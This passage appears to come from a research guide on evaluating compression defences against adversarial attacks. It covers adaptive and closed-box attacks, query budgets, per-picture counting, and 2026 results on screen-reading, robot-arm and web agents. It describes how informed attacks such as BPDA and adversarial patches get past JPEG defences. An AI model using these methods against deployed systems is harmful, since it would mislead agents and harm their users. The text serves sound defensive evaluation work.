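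For a similar reason, the transfer attack needs two substitute models, one without the compressor and one with it. Perturbations made on the first show how much rounding erases when the attacker has not planned for it, while those made on the second show what an attacker who knows about the compressor could get past it.

An attack that fails should also be tested on a target known to be vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues used a test devised by Zimmermann and others, which retrains the last layer of the classifier so that every test picture has a known adversarial example nearby. If the attack can't find one, it is too weak. The original evaluation of the multi-resolution defence passed this test on only 60% of pictures. For a compression defence, the known examples must still differ from the originals after compression, or no classifier could tell them apart.

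Errors in the attack code can also make a defence look weaker than it is. An earlier version of the evaluation by Zhang and colleagues had a bug that produced perturbations up to ten times the permitted size. They now save the finished pictures and use a separate script to test them against the original defence. For a compression defence, the files must be lossless, because saving them as JPEGs would compress each picture an extra time. The script should measure the perturbation before the defence compresses the picture.

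### Query budgets and tuning

Researchers should report the query budget for every closed-box result. Carlini and colleagues say that closed-box attacks on ordinary image classifiers can need more than 100,000 queries, and they suggest doubling the number of attack steps to see whether the attack's success rate still rises. A defender can reasonably limit queries in a test if the real service enforces such a limit, but that doesn't justify limiting the computation attackers do on their own machines.

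Long tests are practical on a small sample. Räber and colleagues measured 8 milliseconds per picture for ResNet-50 with JPEG. At that speed, 100,000 queries on each of 100 pictures would take about 22 hours, and the same test on 1,000 pictures would take about nine days. An evaluator could run 10,000 queries per picture on the full set and use the smaller sample to see what happens beyond that point.

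A graph of attack results is more useful than a single number. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of closed-box attacks, plots success against the number of queries for score-based attacks, and adversarial distance against the number of queries for label-only attacks. A success curve that is still rising at the query limit means the attack ran out of queries, while a flat curve means it stalled and may need different settings. The average number of queries in successful attacks doesn't show which of these happened, because it leaves out every failure.

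Each attack also needs new settings for the defended model. In tests by Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, JPEG would have appeared to give about three times as much protection against the unaware attack if HopSkipJump's probe length had been left at its default instead of tuned. The attack must also be tuned for the undefended classifier, or the comparison will understate the defence's protection. It is best to choose the settings on a separate set of images and to report how many queries this took.

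### Counting picture by picture

Different attacks often fool the classifier on different pictures, so the accuracy under the best single attack can greatly overstate the defence's robustness. Athalye et al. and Carlini et al. both recommend recording the best attack for each picture instead, so that a picture counts as correct only if the classifier gets it right under every attack.

Suppose a classifier behind a compressor gets 1,000 test pictures right before any attack. BPDA breaks 400 of them and Square Attack also breaks 400, with 150 pictures broken by both. Accuracy is 60% under either attack alone. But the number of pictures broken by at least one is

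400 + 400 − 150 = 650

so accuracy over both attacks is 35%. The two separate figures of 60% could not have revealed this. Depending on the overlap, they are consistent with a combined accuracy anywhere from 20% to 60%.

The sampling error is fairly small. For 350 survivors out of 1,000, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.03

or about 3 percentage points. With 100 pictures it would be about 9 points. This margin covers only the choice of pictures. A stronger attack could lower the true figure by much more.

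The example also shows how averages can hide gradient masking. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, flags an evaluation if Square Attack leaves lower accuracy than the gradient attacks. Here both leave 60%, so RobustBench would not flag the evaluation. Yet Square Attack broke 250 pictures that BPDA missed, and each is evidence that BPDA could do better. Carlini and colleagues suggest examining what such pictures have in common. With a compressor, an obvious check is whether their coefficients lie far from the rounding thresholds.

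Testing a defence with several similar attacks adds little over using the strongest one. Zhang and colleagues ran two gradient attacks that used the same main trick, which left 11.3% and 13.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Taking the more successful attack for each picture lowered accuracy only to 10.9%.

Combining results also changes which attacker they describe. The 35% in the example applies to an attacker with full access, because BPDA needs the classifier's weights. A figure for closed-box attackers should combine only query and transfer attacks. If two query attacks were each allowed 10,000 queries per picture, their combined accuracy applies to an attacker allowed 20,000.

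Random defences need one more rule, because a lucky draw can make any attack look successful. Athalye and colleagues also used a stricter count for some of the random defences they tested, in which an attack succeeded only if the classifier was wrong in all ten trials. An attacker who needs only one mistake would succeed more often than under this count, so it would be useful to also report how many attacks fool the classifier at least once.

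### JPEG tests in 2026

Recent papers still vary in how much their attackers know. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* describes its transfer test as non-adaptive. Three other papers tested JPEG against attacks that used gradients, and no attack in those tests queried the compressed system for scores or labels.

*MissClick* tests JPEG against an attack that has full access to a screen-reading model but doesn't account for compression. It therefore warns that the results don't establish robustness to an attacker who knows about the defence. Compression at quality 75 cut untargeted success from about 75% to 19.61% on the model OS-Atlas and from about 73% to 16.83% on UGround. A slight Gaussian blur worked about as well, reducing success to 20.92% and 13.09%, so the protection isn't specific to compression.

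JPEG compression itself caused some of the remaining failures. It lowered OS-Atlas's accuracy on unattacked screenshots from 84.20% to 79.25%, so compression alone made the model fail at least 5.9% of the tasks it had got right. The test counted such failures as successful attacks. Testing the model on compressed clean screenshots from the same tasks would have shown how many failures compression caused.

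In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) tested an attacker who knew the defence used JPEG. In simulation, they attacked models that control a robot arm from camera images by digitally pasting a small patch over the gripper in the wrist camera's image. The attacker could change the patch freely but nothing else in the image. Without compression, the patch made the robot fail nearly all the tasks it could otherwise complete. With JPEG at quality 50, the attack succeeded 2% of the time. When Tae and Lee included JPEG in the PGD loop that designed the patch, the success rate rose to 28.7%.

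The attack used gradients, so the 28.7% doesn't measure what a closed-box attacker could achieve. It does show that the unaware test had understated the attack's success about fourteenfold. Tae and Lee conclude that JPEG can serve as a simple mitigation, since the informed attack was still much weaker than the attack without compression. But they report only one informed attack at one quality setting. Räber and colleagues found that the choice of replacement for JPEG's rounding could change accuracy more than threefold, so a better replacement might raise the attack's success considerably above 28.7%.

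JPEG lost more of its apparent protection in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, which tested models that operate web pages. On 60 pages from online shops, accuracy with JPEG at quality 60 fell from 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about the compression to 8.3% under BPDA. The sample is small, but the 95% intervals, 28.3–51.7% and 1.7–16.7%, don't overlap.
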